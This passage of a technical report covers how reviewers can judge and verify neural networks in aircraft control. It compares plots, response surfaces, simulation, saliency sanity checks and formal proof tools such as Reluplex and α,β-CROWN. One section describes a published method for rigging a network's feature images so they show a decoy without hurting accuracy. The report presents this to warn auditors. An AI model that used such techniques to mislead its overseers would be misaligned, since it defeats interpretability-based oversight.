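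| Shows | Exact values, such as weights and errors, or the output along one input | The shape of one output over two inputs | The behaviour of the whole aircraft over time, including changes in the weights |
| Hides | The network's behaviour (weight diagram) or its cause (curve) | Anything behind a ridge, exact heights, and the effect of the inputs held fixed | Every situation outside the chosen scenarios, and often the cause of what happens |
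| Reader must know | How units work (weight diagram) or just the permitted limits (curve) | Which inputs the engineer fixed, and at what values | How the aircraft ought to fly |
| Main cost | A few minutes, for a small network | Hundreds or thousands of runs of the network, plus time spent rotating the plot | A realistic model of the aircraft, and often a pilot |
| Typical question | Does the output stay within its limit? | Where does the output change sharply? | Can a pilot fly the aircraft safely after a failure? |

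A plot of the network leaves out the aircraft, the pilot and time. Only a simulation can answer questions that depend on these, such as whether a pilot's control inputs will start to oscillate. Online-learning networks nearly always need simulation, because their weights change as they learn and a plot shows only one set of weights. But simulation is a poor way to check that an output stays within its limit over a whole range of inputs, because each simulated flight follows only one path through that range.

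Choosing between two- and three-dimensional views is harder, because a contour map and a response surface can contain the same heights. They differ in how easily people can use them. Researchers have tested this difference many times, though mostly with other kinds of data.

### The case against a third dimension

*Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices* (Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory, 2013) gives the main reasons to require a specific justification for drawing abstract data in three dimensions. Like three-dimensional response surfaces, these plots hide some areas and distort heights. Their depth is also ambiguous, and people have trouble navigating them. Rotating the plot helps but takes time. Clouds of separate points are among the worst cases because they have no surface for shading to show depth.

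They tested the argument on projections of 75 data sets whose points belonged to known classes, using four projection methods, including principal component analysis and t-SNE. They drew each result as a flat plot, a three-dimensional plot that the viewer could rotate, and a matrix of flat plots, one for each pair of axes. Two trained people each spent about 80 hours rating how clearly every class stood apart from the others, on a scale from 1 to 5.

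The table shows how many data sets fell into each group. A more elaborate view counted as better only if it raised the rating of at least one class by two points.

| Projection method | Flat plot was enough | Matrix was better | Rotating plot was better still | No view showed the classes | Method did not run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 43 | 18 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Robust version of the same | 36 | 17 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
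| Multidimensional scaling | 47 | 12 | 3 | 11 | 2 |
| t-SNE | 49 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Free choice among all four | 63 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

When the projection method could be chosen freely, the rotating plot never added anything, even though Sedlmair and colleagues had designed 24 of the data sets to favour it. They recommend trying another projection method before adding an axis, which is good advice for a reviewer whose picture of a network's activations shows no groups. *Revisiting Dimensionality Reduction Techniques for Visual Cluster Analysis* (2021) likewise found that twelve methods produced different patterns from the same data. Someone still has to choose the methods and explain them, and *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?* reports that many users do not know how to interpret projections.

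The study used only two raters, one of whom was also an author. It measured what they could see, not how quickly or accurately a larger group could work, and it relied on earlier research for the extra time that rotation takes. The two raters' ratings agreed closely, even though one tended to prefer three-dimensional plots and the other two-dimensional ones. A reviewer's preference for a display is therefore weak evidence that it shows more.

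A third dimension can also make things harder to find again. In 2002, Cockburn and McKenzie had 69 computer science students arrange pictures of web pages and then find particular ones as quickly as possible. Each student used a flat surface, a sloping one or a full three-dimensional space, either on a screen or as a physical model with cards hanging from fishing line. The students searched among 33 pages, then 66, then 99.

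Across the screen and physical versions, the average search took 3.7 seconds on the flat surface, 3.8 on the slope and 4.8 in the full space. This increase is described as significant in the discussion of the results, but the overall test gave a probability of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The clearest difference was between the physical models, where searches took 2.6 seconds on the flat surface and 3.6 in the full space. On the screen, search times did not differ significantly between the three arrangements.

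The students seldom had trouble with cards hiding one another in the physical space. More often, they forgot where they had put a group of pages. An engineer who arranges a network's layers around a reviewer in a virtual room should expect the same problem.

### When depth helps

The best argument for three-dimensional views is that some data have a real shape, and that moving and stereoscopic displays convey depth much better than a still picture. Sedlmair and colleagues themselves accept that interactive three-dimensional views often work better for data about physical space. A response surface is continuous, unlike a cloud of points, so shading can reveal its form even though it is not a physical object.

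Experiments with maps are the closest match. St. John, Oonk and Cowen (2000), in *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain*, showed people pieces of land measuring seven miles by nine. The landscape appeared as a shaded model from an angle of 45 degrees, as a shaded model from directly above, or as a contour map with colours for altitude. They set three tasks:

- Eighteen people imagined standing in the middle of the map and chose the view they would see from four pictures. They were faster with the shaded models than with the contour map. The gain in accuracy was small and not statistically significant.
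- Twenty-seven people judged whether someone at point A could see point B. They were faster with the 45-degree model than with the contour map, and about equally accurate.
- Another 27 people judged which of two points was higher. They were more accurate with the contour map than with either model, and their times did not differ significantly.

The results support the hypothesis that three-dimensional views help people understand shape, while flat views help them judge relative position. The differences were larger in an earlier experiment with simple blocks. In one task, people counted the moves needed to get from a marked cube to a ball suspended above the block, and were faster and more accurate with flat views from the top, front and side.

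That result does not fit well with a competing rule, the proximity compatibility principle. *Combining 2D and 3D Views for Orientation and Relative* explains that, under this principle, three-dimensional displays should help with tasks that combine several spatial dimensions, and flat displays should help with tasks that concern one or two. Getting from the cube to the ball involves all three dimensions, yet the flat views worked better. A reviewer can choose better by considering whether the judgement has to be precise.

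A response surface is therefore a good place to start when the reviewer wants to know whether the output has ridges, cliffs or holes. The reviewer should switch to contours or a slice to decide whether a peak exceeds its limit. *Visualization Task Performance with 2D, 3D, and Combination Displays* (Tory, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2006) reports similar findings from a later series of experiments. Three-dimensional displays with cues such as shadows worked well for approximate positioning, but not for precise positioning, except perhaps with a good viewing angle or a measuring tool.

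A shaded model seen from directly above may be a useful compromise. In the first terrain task, it did as well as one seen from 45 degrees, and from above, ridges don't hide any of the terrain. It was poor for comparing heights, but an engineer could add contour lines to it.

The strongest evidence for stereo and motion comes from *Evaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Information Nets in Three Dimensions* (Ware and Franck, 1996). Each of its three experiments had 11 participants, who looked at a random network of boxes joined by lines. Two boxes were red, and the participants had to decide whether a path of exactly two lines connected them. Half of the trials had such a path, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

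The error rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of boxes:

error rate in % = C × number of boxes

A smaller C means people can cope with a larger network at the same error rate. The last column comes from a separate experiment with 75 boxes, and its figures for motion are averages over three ways of producing motion.

| Display | C | Boxes at a 20% error rate | Errors with 75 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
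| Flat | 0.369 | 54 | 26% |
| Stereo only | 0.232 | 86 | 15.4% |
| Motion only | 0.167 | 120 | 11.4% |
| Stereo and motion | 0.123 | 163 | 7.5% |

People could handle a network three times as large with stereo and motion together as with a flat picture. Motion alone helped more than stereo alone, and accuracy was about the same whether the picture turned by itself, followed the mouse or responded to the viewer's head movements. A reviewer can therefore get much of the benefit by rotating a plot on an ordinary screen. A still perspective picture was not significantly better than a flat one, so a three-dimensional network diagram loses its main advantage when an engineer prints it in a report.

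The factor of three probably overstates the benefit. Ware and Franck made the flat picture by removing the depth from a random three-dimensional layout, which left many lines crossing or overlapping, whereas software that lays out flat diagrams normally tries to avoid crossings. Ware and Franck also conceded that motion might have helped by separating the overlapping lines rather than by conveying depth, in which case shaking the boxes of a flat diagram at random might work just as well.

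Later experiments found larger gains. In *Reevaluating Stereo and Motion Cues for Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, Ware and Mitchell (2005) reported a tenfold increase over a flat display. *Visualizing Graphs in Three Dimensions*, which used a very high-resolution stereo screen, also found a much greater benefit than the earlier studies.

Even real depth does not help with every task. People using Cockburn and McKenzie's physical model saw it with both eyes and often moved their heads around it, but they were still slower than people using the flat version. The evidence supports using stereo and motion for tracing connections, but not for remembering where things are.

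### How far the experiments apply to neural networks

None of these participants was judging a trained network, so the results carry over only where the data and the task are similar.

The terrain experiments apply best here, because a response surface shows output as height. Judging whether point B is visible from point A resembles judging whether an aircraft would cross a ridge in the output when moving from one flight condition to another. Unlike land, a response surface has no natural vertical scale, so the engineer's choice of scale can make the same cliff look gentle or alarming.

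The scatterplot results should apply fairly well to projections of activations, which are also data reduced to fewer dimensions. But half of the data sets in the study had seven dimensions or fewer, and none had more than 159, whereas a layer may have thousands of units. The raters also saw every class in its own colour, but a reviewer looking for an unexpected group has no colour to mark it.

The path-tracing results apply less well to ordinary neural network diagrams. In a fully connected network with one hidden layer, a two-step path joins every input to every output, so the participants' question always has the same answer. A reviewer wants to know how strong the paths are and whether they cancel. Ordinary network diagrams are also much denser than the test diagrams. A test diagram with 99 boxes had 132 lines, while two fully connected layers of 50 units have 2,500 lines between them.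 The results are more relevant to sparse networks, such as a pruned attribution graph, or to the networks with real coordinates that Drouhard drew.

The participants also differed from reviewers. Most were students or staff at engineering organisations, and they took seconds to answer questions with known answers, whereas a reviewer may study one network for weeks without knowing whether it contains a fault. Magana and colleagues' headset lesson, the only direct comparison on a neural network, did not test fault-finding either.

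### Judging a particular display

One response surface can be much more useful than another, and the gap can be wider than that between a response surface and a contour map, so the reviewer has to judge the particular display as well as its type. Darrah's chapter cites a two-page paper, *On evaluating information visualization techniques* (Freitas, Luzzardi and colleagues, 2002). The table lists six of the paper's criteria, each with a question a reviewer could ask.

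| Criterion | Question for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Information coding | Does each colour, height or width stand for one stated quantity? |
| Spatial organisation | Can I see the parts I need to compare at the same time? |
| Data set reduction | What did the software leave out, and can I bring it back? |
| Navigation and querying | Can I select a point and read its exact value? |
| State transition | When I move a slider or rotate the plot, can I follow what changes? |
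| Orientation and help | Can I tell where I am and get back to the starting view? |

A Hinton diagram does well on information coding, while a three-dimensional plot often does badly on spatial organisation because parts of it are hidden. A simulation may let the reviewer watch an aircraft roll but not look up the network's output at that moment, so it is weak on querying unless the display includes the recorded signals.

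*Applying user-centered approach to interactive visualisation design* makes the related point that an evaluation has to cover both the picture and how people interact with it. This matters when a developer demonstrates a rotating plot and then submits a screenshot as evidence, because the screenshot preserves the visual coding but can't be navigated.

The six criteria help to reject a poor display quickly, but none of them concerns whether the reviewer judges the network correctly. A display that meets all six could still lead a reviewer to approve a faulty network.

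### A jump at one airspeed

Suppose a pre-trained network supplies a correction to an aircraft's pitch acceleration. In tests at an angle of attack of 5 degrees, the correction jumps by about 3 degrees per second squared at Mach 0.6. Nothing about the aircraft changes suddenly at that speed, so a reviewer suspects the network.

The cause, which the reviewer does not yet know, is a single hidden unit:

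h = s(400 × speed + 2 × angle − 250)

Speed is given as a Mach number and angle of attack in degrees. The network multiplies h by 3 and adds the result to its output. At 5 degrees, the unit's total input is 0 at Mach 0.6, so the unit switches there.

A weight diagram would show that the weight on speed is unusually large, but it would understate the effect of the angle. The square for the speed weight would have 200 times the area of the square for the angle weight, so the unit would seem to respond to speed alone. But angles in degrees are much larger numbers than Mach numbers. Raising the angle by 15 degrees adds 30 to the total, as much as raising the speed by Mach 0.075. The diagram also cannot show whether another unit cancels the jump.

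A response surface over speed and angle would show the jump as a diagonal cliff, at Mach 0.625 when the angle is 0 degrees, Mach 0.6 at 5 degrees and Mach 0.55 at 15 degrees. The jump seemed to occur at a single airspeed because all the tests used the same angle. The engineer needs a fine grid to see the cliff clearly, because 80% of the jump happens within a range of Mach 0.011. The surface would not show which unit causes the jump or how much the jump affects the flight.

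A simulated flight would show the effect, but only if the reviewer chose the right manoeuvre. If the aircraft accelerates gently at a constant angle of attack, gaining Mach 0.01 every second, it takes 1.1 seconds to cross the steep part of the cliff. The feedback controller may compensate for most of the change, and the pilot may hardly notice. If the aircraft stays at Mach 0.6 while the pilot raises the angle by 10 degrees per second, it crosses the steep part in 0.22 seconds. If the angle then wavers around 5 degrees, the extra correction will switch on and off repeatedly.

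The order therefore matters. A reviewer who went straight to the simulator, thinking the jump belonged to one airspeed, would probably have tried the gentle acceleration and seen nothing wrong. A better order is:

1. Draw a curve of the output against speed at closely spaced points, to confirm the jump and measure its width.
2. Draw the response surface with and without the software's input limits, to check that the cliff comes from the network.
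3. Mark the cliff's exact position on a contour map and use it to choose manoeuvres that cross the cliff quickly, slowly and repeatedly.
4. Fly those manoeuvres in the simulator, with the network on and off.
5. Use a weight diagram to find the cause.

If the specification limits how fast the correction may change with speed, the curve is enough to fail verification, and the reviewer may be able to stop there. The simulation is for validation and helps the project team decide how urgent the repair is.

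The weight diagram comes last because the reviewer can judge the jump without knowing which unit causes it. The engineer does need to know this to repair the network. Before drawing the diagram, the engineer should multiply each weight by the range of its input. If speed runs from 0 to Mach 1.6 and the angle from 0 to 20 degrees, the scaled weights are 640 and 40. The square for the angle is then a sixteenth the size of the square for speed, and a reader can see that both inputs matter. If the network is too large for a weight diagram, the engineer could instead plot the activations of the hidden units along the curve from step 1 and look for units that switch at the jump.

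For a network that learns online, engineers should run the simulation first. The cliff in the response surface may exist for only part of a flight, so they should record the weights throughout the run and draw the surface using the weights from just before and just after the jump.

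## Finding out whether a picture misleads, and confirming what it suggests

The curve and the response surface in the last example came from running the network, so both would have changed if its weights had. Some pictures hardly depend on the weights. A picture that does depend on them may still cover so little of the operating envelope that it misses the fault. An accurate picture can also raise a reviewer's confidence without improving the verdict. Reviewers can test for each of these problems.

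### Heat maps that ignore the weights

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in heat maps over an input image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests. In one, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, working back from the output layer, and redrew the map after each step. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a second network until it had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a map barely changes in either test, it cannot explain what the network has learned.

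The table shows what happened when they randomised the weights.

| Method | How it differs from the others | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Marks pixels whose change would most alter the score | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the last layer's feature maps | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Like the gradient, but discards negative values on the way back | Almost none |
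| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies the two previous maps together | Almost none |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness | Looks similar, but the signs are scrambled |

The last row is the most likely to fool a reviewer. If the image is a white digit on a black background, every background pixel has a brightness of 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are. Only the digit's pixels can have nonzero values, so the map shows a neat digit even if the network is random. Drawing positive and negative values in different colours reveals the problem, because the signs no longer match those in the original map. This mismatch isn't visible in a map that shows only the size of each value.

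Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, an image filter that contains no network, and its output looked strikingly like several of the heat maps. A heat map that crisply outlines a runway may therefore show a reviewer only the edges in the image, and nothing about how the network reached its output.

The weight test needs no retraining, so a reviewer can reasonably ask for it with any heat map. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a version that randomises ten layers chosen at random and scores the result as

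degradation = 1 − |correlation between the two maps|

A correlation of 0.9 gives a degradation of 0.1, which is worrying. The formula ignores the sign of the correlation, so if randomising the weights turned all the evidence for a runway into evidence against it, the degradation would be 0. The reviewer should therefore see the two maps as well as the score.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses weight randomisation only as a complementary check and acknowledges its important shortcomings. One is that the result depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation passed a modified test in which each image contained two objects and only one determined the label.

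That modified test also helps a reviewer, because everyone knows where the heat should be. Engineers could paste a runway and an unrelated building into the same image, train one small network to classify the runway and another to classify the building, and see whether the heat moves. If the heat stays in the same place for both networks, the heat-map method is not worth using on the real network.

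### Comparing with a random network

The same idea works for other pictures. Méloux and colleagues take their title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues recommend running every analysis of a trained network on randomised copies of it too, and treating a finding as real only if the trained network's result stands out from the results for the copies.

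Twenty random copies of the network are enough for a basic test. Suppose the picture is a projection of activations, and the engineer scores how well it separates the classes. If the trained network were no different from the random copies, it would have a 1 in 21 chance (about 4.8%) of scoring highest. The comparison is needed because a random network can score surprisingly well, as one did on Rauber and colleagues' handwritten digits.

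Studies of language models have found the same problem in features, the units that researchers extract with a second network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and from copies with random weights. They had another AI model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted when the feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. However, features from the random models tended to respond to one token or a few, whereas those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A label such as "responds to the word *runway*" is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about runways.

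Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and instead froze part of the second network at random values. Its features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training. Using the features to edit the model's behaviour scored 0.73 with the frozen parts, compared with 0.72 after full training. The editing result is more worrying for a reviewer, because suppressing a feature and watching the answer change seems like a strong check. That check would be more convincing if the engineers also suppressed a few features from a partly random network and showed that these had less effect.

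In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four types of second network they tried reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. This matters because reviewers are often looking for rare conditions.

Curves and response surfaces plot the network's own output, so they don't need a statistical comparison. Running the plotting program once on a network with random weights is still worthwhile. If the surface stays the same, the program is reading the wrong file.

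### Feature images

A feature image is a picture that a program builds to activate one unit as strongly as possible. The program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the unit's activation. For a unit that detects feathers, the result usually looks feathery.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a developer can make these images show anything. They added a few units to an image classifier, including a detector E that outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for a picture that a program is building. If F is the original feather unit, D is a unit that detects doughnuts and k is a very large number, the circuit works roughly like this:

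B = max(0, D − k × E)

C = max(0, F − k × (1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph of a bird, E is 1, so B is 0 and A equals F. The new unit A therefore detects feathers as before. While a program builds a feature image, E is 0, so C is 0 and A equals D, and the finished image shows a doughnut. When Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also used another method, which needs no detector, to make all 512 units in a layer of a different network produce nearly identical images with no loss of accuracy.

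Few developers would do this on purpose, but Geirhos and colleagues also found a problem in an ordinary network. They built feature images for its output classes, fed them back in, and compared the activations in each layer with those for real photographs. In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a cat feature image were no closer to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of some other class, so the network was processing the synthetic images differently from the real ones.

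A feature image shows where a unit's activation is highest, and a second one can show where it is lowest, but together they don't determine the activation for other images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, no way of predicting the activation from these two images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing the midpoint. If the activation runs from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every photograph is never wrong by more than 0.5.

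They advise using feature images to explore a network but not to confirm anything about it, and consider these images unreliable for an outside auditor who did not train the network. An independent reviewer is in that position, but can still use a feature image to form a guess about a unit and then check the guess on real photographs.

### One slice in a million

Even a picture that depends entirely on the network can show almost none of it. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a good example because researchers have both plotted its networks and proved properties of them. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Developers replaced the table with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes.

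Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height determine which of the 45 networks the system uses. Each network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

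With 100 values for each of the five inputs, the grid has 100⁵ (ten billion) points. A map that varies two inputs and holds the other three fixed has 100² (ten thousand) points, so it shows one millionth of the grid. To see the whole grid for all 45 networks, a reviewer would have to look at 45 million maps, which would take about 17 months at one map per second without a break.

Even then, the reviewer would not see what happens between the grid points. Consider a network with one input x and three hidden units:

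h1 = max(0, 1000x − 303)

h2 = max(0, 1000x − 305)

h3 = max(0, 1000x − 307)

y = h1 − 2 × h2 + h3

At x = 0.30, all three units are 0, and so is y. At x = 0.31, they are 7, 5 and 3, and y is 7 − 10 + 3 = 0. y is also 0 at all the remaining multiples of 0.01, so a curve drawn with that spacing is flat. But at x = 0.305, h1 is 2, the other two units are 0, and y is 2.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, mapped the advice in a head-on encounter, seen from above, with a colour for each piece of advice. They pointed out that the map came from a finite set of samples, so the advice could be wrong at an input that was not sampled. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which has the same limitation.

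### Proving a property

Reluplex, a program by Katz and colleagues, searches for an input that violates a stated property. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for every point in the region, including those between grid points.

The program relies on the activation function that the ACAS Xu networks use, max(0, total). A unit with this function is either off, with an activation of 0, or on, with an activation equal to its total. Once the program has determined which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can handle.

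Suppose the property for the small network above is that y never exceeds 1. If all three units are off, y is 0. If only h1 is on, x lies between 0.303 and 0.305 and y = 1000x − 303. At x = 0.3045, for example, y is 1.5, so the program reports this input as a counterexample. If the limit had been 3, the program would have checked the remaining combinations, found no counterexample and reported a proof.

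Three units have eight on-off combinations, but the 300 units in an ACAS Xu network have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids checking most of them. It starts from trial values that may break some of the rules and corrects them step by step. It assumes that a unit is on or off only after correcting it five times. Katz and colleagues often found that after such assumptions about roughly 10% of the units, the states of the rest followed.

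They checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set value | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
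| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the aircraft are far apart in height, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was a weak left turn, the next is the same or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The result in the third row covers every input in the stated region, which no number of maps could do. For the network in the last row, simulations had already revealed a discrepancy with the original table. The counterexample confirmed the discrepancy by supplying an exact input, and the developers planned to deal with it by retraining the network.

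The 35 violations in the second row arose because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice and may therefore keep recommending a turn when the intruder is already far away. The engineers later decided that this was acceptable, so the property needed correcting rather than the networks. Reviewers still have to judge whether a counterexample is a real fault, as they do with an odd shape in a plot.

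Reluplex also measured how far inputs could move before the advice changed. At one of the five points it tested, changing every input by up to 0.025 never altered the advice, but changing them by up to 0.05 could. A map centred on that point would need a spacing well below 0.05 to have much chance of showing the boundary, and even then the boundary might lie in a direction the map doesn't show.

The proofs also have limits. Katz and colleagues used rounded arithmetic for speed and monitored the accumulated error, but they acknowledge that this does not completely guarantee a correct answer. The properties also concern only the advice. Katz and colleagues left for future work the question of whether aircraft that follow it will avoid each other.

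### Proof tools in 2026

The ACAS Xu properties have since become a standard test for proof tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest yearly contest, which included 186 ACAS Xu checks with a limit of 116 seconds each. Reluplex had taken an average of 2.7 hours on each network for which it proved the first property in the table above.

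The best tools now take a whole region of inputs and calculate limits that the output cannot exceed anywhere in it. For the small network with the hidden spike, every unit is off when x is between 0 and 0.3, so one calculation proves that y is 0 throughout that region. Between 0.30 and 0.31, the units can reach 7, 5 and 3. If the tool treats them as independent, it can conclude only that y lies between −10 and 10. It then splits the region in two, or considers a unit's on and off states separately, and repeats the calculation. Graphics processors can work on many of these pieces at once.

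The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 checks in the main part of the contest, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, whose developers had AI write the code, came second with 3,108. α,β-CROWN can handle sigmoid units and several other types, whereas Reluplex needed units that are either on or off.

Large networks are still difficult to verify. One test in the contest used an image classifier with 138 million weights, but it covered only small changes to particular images. The vision transformers, which belong to the same family as current language models, had only two or three layers. α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 5% of 60,000 checks on six medium-sized image classifiers, even though it had 1,000 seconds for each check and the developers had trained the classifiers to be easy to verify. A reviewer can reasonably ask for proofs about a network like those in ACAS Xu or the F-15,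 but not for proofs that cover everything a large camera-based network might see.

Proof tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a violation without a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, did so 94 times. The organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one. They also test the tools much as seeded faults are used to test people, by including problems whose answers they know in advance and others with counterexamples that are deliberately hard to find.

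A counterexample is much easier to check than a proof, because anyone can run the network on the input and look at the output. When a tool reports a proof, the reviewer's best protection is to check the same property with a second, independently written tool. Ladner and colleagues hope that tools will eventually have to produce proofs that another program can check.

### Confidence without accuracy

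Reviewers can also misread a picture that is faithful and complete. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about two popular tools for explaining models. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. They build models for a living, so a reviewer who has never trained a network could easily do worse.

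Newer studies add little direct evidence. Geirhos and colleagues cite several experiments, the latest from 2024, in which people struggled to understand feature images. Sharma and Rawassizadeh measured students' trust in each tool but did not check whether the tools deserved it.

Zohra and Johnson (2025), in *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks*, asked people who maintain networks how well their tools work. So far they have interviewed four academic researchers, one of whom has also worked in industry. The tools helped them see that something was wrong but rarely why, so they printed values, wrote their own scripts and ran small tests. One wanted a tool that, when the error rose, would recommend a remedy such as a smaller step size. Another thought that deeper problems would always need a person. Four interviews are a small basis for any conclusion, and the study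 did not compare participants' confidence with how often they were right.

A project team needs to make that comparison before it relies on a picture, and it can do so with its own reviewers and its own kind of network.

### A trial with seeded faults

Suppose a project wants to know whether response surfaces help its reviewers. Engineers prepare some sound networks and put a known fault into copies of others. They might change a bias so that two hidden units cancel out, as in the nine-number network, or remove all the training data for one flight condition. As with the reference pictures, some of the sound networks should have odd-looking surfaces.

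The organisers then divide the reviewers into two groups at random. Both groups receive the specification and the test results, but only one receives the pictures. Each group judges 30 faulty networks and 30 sound ones, without knowing how many are faulty. Imagine these results:

| | With pictures | Without pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty networks flagged | 24 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Sound networks flagged | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
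| Correct verdicts | 42 of 60 | 42 of 60 |

The detection rate was 80% with pictures, up from 60% without them, but reviewers with pictures also flagged twice as many sound networks, which a report of only the first row would leave out.

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's ability from their willingness to say yes, combines the two rates in one score:

d′ = z(share of faulty networks flagged) − z(share of sound networks flagged)

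The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A share of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.6 becomes 0.25 and 0.8 becomes 0.84. Shares below 0.5 give the same values with a minus sign, so 0.4 becomes −0.25 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. A reviewer who guesses has a d′ of 0.

With pictures: d′ = 0.84 − (−0.25) = 1.09

Without pictures: d′ = 0.25 − (−0.84) = 1.09

The pictures made reviewers more suspicious but no better at telling faulty networks from sound ones. The pictures would have helped if the group that had them had flagged 24 faulty networks and still only 6 sound ones, giving it a d′ of 1.68.

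Making reviewers more suspicious can still be useful. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 networks are faulty. At these rates, reviewers with pictures would flag 40 of the faulty networks and 380 sound ones, while reviewers without pictures would flag 30 and 190. Reviewers with pictures would therefore catch ten more faulty networks but raise 190 more false alarms, which may be worthwhile if a quick test can clear each one. But telling reviewers to flag anything doubtful could probably achieve much the same effect without pictures.

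A trial of this size can detect only a large difference. If every verdict is independent, the 95% margin on the difference between the two scores is about ±1, so the trial could miss a considerable benefit or harm from the pictures. Reducing the margin to ±0.3 would take slightly more than 300 networks of each kind per group. Verdicts from the same reviewer are not fully independent, so the real margin is probably wider.

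Two additions would make the trial more informative. Reviewers could give a percentage for how sure they are of each verdict. If the group with pictures is 85% sure on average but right only 70% of the time, the pictures have made its members overconfident. The organisers could also give a third group convincing pictures from the wrong network. If that group becomes just as confident as the one with the right pictures, the confidence comes from having a picture rather than from what it shows.

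### From a suspicion to evidence

However well a reviewer reads pictures, a suspicion still needs confirmation. The sudden jump near Mach 0.6 from the previous section shows how to get it. The reviewer first writes the suspicion down as a property that is either true or false:

*For every speed from Mach 0.5 to 0.7 and every angle of attack from 0 to 20 degrees, raising the speed by Mach 0.01 changes the correction by no more than 0.5 degrees per second squared.*

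The limit should come from the specification or the flight engineers, and the reviewer should set it before running any test. A limit chosen by looking at the plot will tend to confirm whatever the plot suggested. *AI Verification Tools*, a set of slides by Agogino from NASA's Ames Research Center, lists FRET, a program that converts requirements in ordinary language into formal ones.

The easiest next step is to test the property where the picture looks worst. At an angle of 5 degrees, the hidden unit behind the jump contributes 0.36 to the correction at Mach 0.595 and 2.64 at Mach 0.605. If the rest of the network hardly changes over that interval, the correction jumps by about 2.3, and this one failed test proves that the network violates the property. If the test passes, there could still be a violation elsewhere. The engineers could then search for failures with a program such as NASA's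 AdaStress, which learns which conditions are most likely to cause one and does not need access to the network's internals.

If the search finds nothing, the engineers can try to prove the property. The property compares the network's outputs at two speeds, so the tool must analyse two linked copies of the network at once, which doubles the number of units. Katz and colleagues completed similar proofs only for small networks. The format the competition introduced in 2026 can at least express such properties directly, unlike the old one.

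A proof about an online-learning network covers only its weights at one moment. Darrah and colleagues instead extracted rules from such a network, the dynamic cell structure from the F-15 project. A reviewer can compare the rules with the requirements, and extract them again as the network learns. The network uses the node nearest to each input to produce its output. The extraction program groups the training examples by their nearest node. For each group, it finds the lowest and highest value of every input and output, then combines these ranges into an if-then rule.

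They trained the network on data from an F-15 simulator. Three of the resulting rules, with rounded numbers and one input left out, are:

| Rule | If speed (Mach) is | and altitude (feet) is | and angle of attack (degrees) is | then the first coefficient is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.739 to 0.774 | 20,271 to 21,234 | 2.15 to 2.46 | 0.346 to 0.409 |
| 2 | 0.774 to 0.789 | 19,860 to 20,264 | 1.83 to 2.14 | 0.406 to 0.478 |
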